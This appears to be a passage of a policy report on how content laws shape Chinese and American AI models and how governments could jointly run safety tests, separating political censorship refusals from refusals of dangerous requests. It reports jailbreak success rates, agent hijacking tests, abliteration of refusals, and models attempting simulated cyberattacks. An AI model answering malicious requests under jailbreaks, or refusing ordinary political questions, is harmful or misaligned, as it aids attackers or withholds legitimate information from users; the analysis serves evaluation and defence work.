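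Borrowed text, by contrast, probably makes models from different countries more alike. Haslett and colleagues suggest that Chinese models may have absorbed American values from English text, which makes up about half of the web, or from training on the outputs of American models (distillation). Copying the American practice of training models to be harmless could have the same effect, because avoiding harm is similar to concern for care, on which American respondents scored much higher than Chinese ones. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

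### What would show an effect of law

Of the data rules compared here, only China's content rules name the values a model must uphold, the "core socialist values". These rules give a developer a direct reason to change how a model describes a dissident, but much less reason to change what it says about divorce. This is consistent with the finding that Chinese and American models differ most on political figures and least on private morality. Companies avoiding political trouble for commercial reasons could also produce this pattern.

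It is not obvious how copyright or privacy law would shape a model's values. An opt-out can remove a newspaper from the training data and a privacy filter can remove a home address, but neither selects text by the opinions it expresses. Removing many newspapers of one political leaning might shift a model's views by accident. The Swiss and Norwegian retraining experiments could have tested for this, but they measured knowledge and language skills instead. The gap on freedom in *MÖVE* is therefore not evidence that European copyright or privacy law gives models European values.

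A convincing test of the Chinese rules would need two versions of one model. A developer could post-train the same pretrained model once for Chinese users and once for export, since the 2023 rules don't apply to the export version. Researchers could then ask both versions, in the same language and in many wordings, to write about subjects the rules cover, such as national unity, and subjects they don't, such as euthanasia. If the versions differed only on the subjects the rules cover, the values in the law would be a likely cause.

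Chinese and foreign customers may also want different answers about national unity, so testing one company's models would not be enough to show the effect of the law. The law applies to every developer, whereas customers and company policies vary. If the rules matter, the Chinese versions from several companies should resemble each other more on subjects the rules cover than on other subjects. The four Chinese models that CEIAS tested agreed on Taiwan, which is weak evidence of this pattern. If the companies' models disagreed about national unity as much as they did about euthanasia, company policy would be the better explanation.

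## Consequences for shared safety testing

Safety tests, like studies of censorship, count refusals. Testers ask a model for something dangerous, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, and record whether it declines. A refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square counts the same, so a test that mixes dangerous and political requests can make a heavily censored model appear safe. Governments that test models together need to decide which refusals they want before they compare scores.

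### What governments coordinate in late 2026

The main forum for shared safety testing is a network of government testing institutes that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the EU, but not China. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, develops test methods and has no power over companies.

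The EU has gone further with its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter assess their most advanced models for four risks: cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. xAI signed only the safety chapter, not the separate chapter on copyright. No Chinese company was among the first signatories.

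China has frameworks for the same hazards. TC260, the committee that wrote the 2024 criteria for chatbots, published a non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The framework covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as well as harmful content. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI proposed risk thresholds in four areas that nearly match the EU's. At least one Chinese developer has also delayed a release over such a hazard. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026 for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, which China's content rules don't require.

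Contacts between Washington and Beijing are more limited. Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in September to a dialogue about AI risks and benefits, and to a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Neither meeting is reported to have produced a plan to test models together.

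### The joint language test

The network's second joint test, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. It is the test most relevant to comparisons between countries. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as the test's leaders, along with six other participants, none of which is the United States.

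The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, which required 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The exercise also tested cybersecurity with more than 130,000 prompts and 40 longer tasks.

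Singapore AISI reported that the automatic scores were fairly similar across languages, with some outliers. But people who spoke the languages found errors in the scoring. An outlier may therefore come from a scoring error rather than a weakness in the model. Similar scores in two languages could also hide real differences if the scoring program is less reliable in one of them.

The exercise was about methods and was not meant to rank models or countries. Its prompts also left out political subjects, so it can't show how content rules affect refusals.

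A third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Governments with very different content rules could agree on these hazards too.

### What CAISI found in Chinese models

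The American centre CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, has published more tests of Chinese models than any other government body. Its main results on harmful requests and political content follow.

| Model and date of report | Harmful requests | Political content |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528, September 2025 | Answered 94% under a common jailbreak, against 8% for American models | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American ones |
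| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | No results | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Refused most malicious cyber questions but answered more sensitive biology questions than American models | No results |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Safeguards did not stop it attempting cyberattacks | No results |

The 94% in NIST's summary applies to requests made with a jailbreak, so it doesn't measure how often DeepSeek's model would have helped someone who simply asked. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives similar ranges for public jailbreaks, 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for American models. A gap that wide is unlikely to be noise, but results from three DeepSeek models don't show how Chinese developers' models perform in general.

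CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model may be more robust against jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models. In many cases, the jailbreaks made its answers less detailed. It also answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones.

GLM-5.2's refusals also depended on how the request was made. It refused most of 30 questions with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused when it worked as an agent on ten tasks that involved developing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The tasks had no openly malicious framing, and defenders also write exploits to test their own systems, so helping isn't always wrong. Still, the 30 questions alone would have made the model seem much more cautious about cyberattacks than it is.

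The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 also attempted both exploit development and offensive operations. It completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this result doesn't show whether the model could succeed against a well-defended company.

The political results varied much more by language than the joint test's scores did. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored as DeepSeek R1-0528 in Chinese, but relatively uncensored in English and minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic. Translation errors alone probably don't explain a drop from 26% to 7%, though the joint test used different models and questions.

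CAISI's censorship score is the average share of party talking points that a model's answers agree with. A refusal agrees with none of them, so a model that refused every question would presumably score near zero and appear uncensored. This makes the score a poor guide to models that often refuse, such as DeepSeek's recent ones.

The GLM-5.2 assessment does not break down its results on harmful requests by language, so the model's safeguards might be weaker or stronger for a Chinese-speaking user than the published figures show.

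### How a pooled score can reverse the ranking

Suppose that testers give two models 100 dangerous requests and 100 harmless political ones. The numbers are invented.

| | Dangerous requests refused | Political requests refused | All requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 5% | 47.5% |
| Model B | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If the testers count every refusal as a sign of safety, B scores 60% and A scores 47.5%. B ranks higher only because it refuses to answer political questions. It helps with 40 of the 100 dangerous requests, while A helps with only 10.

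The ranking also depends on the mix of requests. If p is the share of requests that are dangerous, A's pooled score is 90p + 5(1 − p), while B's is always 60. A scores higher than B only when p is above 55/85, or about 65%. Two institutes could test the same models with the same kinds of request and publish opposite rankings because one included more political questions.

If political refusals count as errors, A scores (90 + 95)/2 = 92.5% and B scores (60 + 40)/2 = 50%. This ranks the safer model first, but only by assuming a judgement that the Chinese government rejects. A regulator in Beijing could reasonably say that B is the model that follows Chinese law. If both governments reported the dangerous requests separately, they would still get 90% for A and 60% for B.

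This problem already arises, for example in the headline score of InfoOps Bench, the test of information operations. Even when evaluators keep the results apart, readers may combine them. A reaction to CAISI's report, quoted in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), treated being "easier to subvert" and repeating party narratives as parts of one problem.

Some requests are both political and harmful, such as those to plan a coup and rig an election in Liu and colleagues' first experiment. A shared test should report these in a third column. Otherwise a government could move a request to organise a strike into the "dangerous" column by calling it a threat to public order.

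### What a reliable test would need

Testers should use the developer's home language as well as English. Kimi K2 Thinking would have seemed nearly uncensored in an English-only test, but the minimal pairs showed a larger gap in English, so neither language is enough alone. Native speakers should check the translations and a sample of the scores, as they did in the joint language test.

A test also has to count deflections, although Liu and colleagues' AI reviewers rarely agreed on which replies were deflections. CAISI's method for harmful requests could help. For each cyber question, CAISI listed relevant keywords and measured what percentage of them appeared in the answer, so a long but useless reply scored low. Testers could write similar lists for political requests.

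Safety testers should test the online service and the downloaded model separately, because filters in the service can change the result. CAISI compared GLM-5.2, run from downloaded weights with no additional safeguards, with American models that had their developers' public safeguards, including separate programs that screen dangerous requests. This is a fair test of what someone could do with each product as supplied, since anyone can run GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's service, but it can't show whether Chinese developers train their models to refuse less than American developers do. CAISI cautions that tests through Z.ai's API might give different results.

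The comparison that matters depends on how people use the models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) urges policymakers to base decisions about Chinese open-weight models on a detailed understanding of real-world deployment. The downloaded version of GLM-5.2 is the right one to test for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but not for someone who uses Z.ai's website.

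Small version differences can also matter. Semafor reports that a response from one DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs in China, while a response from a model distilled from it said the evidence showed "internment-type facilities". A test result labelled only "DeepSeek" could refer to either model. CAISI recorded that it had used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, apparently the one Z.ai serves to users, and checked its setup by reproducing two of the developer's published scores. It also found that leaving out Z.ai's recommended prompt lowered maths scores by 5 to 10%. Results reported without the prompt and settings are therefore difficult to reproduce, even with the same model.

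Testers need to compare models from several developers in each country before they attribute a difference to nationality. Even if nationality made no difference, three Chinese models tested alongside three American ones would have the three lowest refusal rates by chance one time in 20.

### Can governments agree on hazards and keep their own content rules?

This idea has support on both sides. In March 2024, scientists including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China signed a statement in Beijing that proposed international red lines for AI. Under these, AI systems should not help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or copy themselves without human approval, among other limits. The proposal did not require governments to agree on what a chatbot may say about them.

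The US government has made a similar argument about military AI. After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions, and that competition between the countries didn't affect this. In the same interview, he called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Governments can evidently agree on one danger while distrusting each other's models, although the military agreement doesn't cover how to test those models.

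In some countries, "safety" already includes political control. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and China's national standard for AI services lists eight political risks alongside discrimination and privacy violations. A Chinese institute that agreed to test "safety" could therefore include questions about separatism without changing its definition. American officials have objected to the term for a different reason. When the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025, it complained that "censorship and regulations" were being justified on national security grounds, according to CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

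Supporters of cooperation can answer this by naming the hazards and avoiding the word. The EU code and the Shanghai thresholds both cover cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. They also cover manipulation, which is much closer to political speech, so a government could agree to test for it and then count a dissident's leaflet as an example. Biological threats and cyberattacks are a better place to start, because the same pathogen or software flaw is dangerous in every country.

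Another objection is that developers use the same post-training to teach models to refuse both dangerous and political requests. A model that learns to avoid dangerous subjects may also become cautious about politics, so a demand for more refusals in biology could lead to more refusals about protests. Removing one kind of refusal without the other may be hard. A technique called abliteration suppresses a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies refusals. If political and dangerous requests trigger the same pattern, suppressing it makes the model more willing to answer both.

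This matters for developers, but testers can still count the two kinds of refusal separately. DeepSeek's results also suggest that the two are only loosely linked, since a model can evidently have strict political limits and weak protection against misuse. R1 refuses many political questions even when people run it themselves, while CAISI used a jailbreak to get an updated version of R1 to answer nearly all malicious requests. A jailbreak might also have weakened the political refusals, so testers should try the same jailbreaks on both kinds of request. They could also check for side effects by measuring political refusals before and after a developer strengthens its safeguards in biology.

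The hardest objection to answer is that the evaluators have national interests. CAISI changed its name again in 2026, replacing "AI" with the Trump administration's preferred term, "super intelligence". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center must assess "adversary" systems and "malign foreign influence" from their use, oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and help ensure American dominance of international standards. A Chinese developer has little reason to consider it a neutral evaluator.

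American commentators have used CAISI's findings in the way such a developer would fear. An August article by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) cites CAISI's reports on security weaknesses and ideological alignment as support for "direct action to degrade China's AI developers". Separating hazards from content in tests would not matter to someone who already holds that view, because both count against the same companies.

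CAISI's numbers may still be right. It published its settings, acknowledged that GLM-5.2 did well in some respects and ran the Kimi K3 tests jointly with Britain's institute. But Britain is an American ally, and Chinese evaluators would be subject to their own government's interests. Results would be more convincing if an American and a Chinese institute ran the same hazard test on the same downloaded files, including models from both countries, and published their scores side by side. If the scores differed, each could inspect the other's setup. Such tests would be limited to open-weight models, which excludes most of the leading American ones.

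### Do data rules stop governments from sharing tests?

There is little sign that they have. The network's members shared thousands of translated prompts even though their copyright and privacy laws differ.

If a test reproduces newspaper articles or textbook pages, the institutes would need permission or a copyright exception in each country. They can usually avoid this by writing new questions, because copyright doesn't protect facts about chemistry or software. Privacy law matters mostly when a test contains real emails or medical records. CAISI's test of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, uses invented emails, calendars and documents. Questions about living politicians involve personal data, but European privacy law did not stop Buyl and colleagues, a team based mainly in Belgium, from studying how models describe politicians.

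Chinese content rules are a more serious obstacle for political tests because they make the answer key hard to publish. To score replies about Tiananmen Square for accuracy, testers need a reference answer stating that the army killed protesters, and a Chinese institute could hardly publish one. The questions can be published, as a Chinese practice set already has been. A test of whether a model explains how to grow a dangerous pathogen does not have this problem.

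Secrecy is a much greater barrier to sharing hazard tests than any data rule. CAISI keeps its cyber and biology safeguard tests private because publishing them could point attackers to useful questions. Developers might also train on published tests, deliberately or not, which would make the scores meaningless. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. CAISI measured a 12-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 on a public software test, and a 19-point gap on a test it had never published. The larger gap on the unpublished test is consistent with public questions having leaked into training data, though the results could differ for other reasons.

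Institutes could share a test without revealing their questions if they agreed on the subjects, difficulty and scoring rules, and each wrote its own private set. If both sets ranked the models in the same order, neither government would have to trust the other's questions. Tools for analysing data without seeing it could in principle also let one institute run its questions on a model held by another, without revealing the questions or receiving the model. This would extend joint testing to closed models, but only if their developers allowed it. NIST lists a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops such tools.
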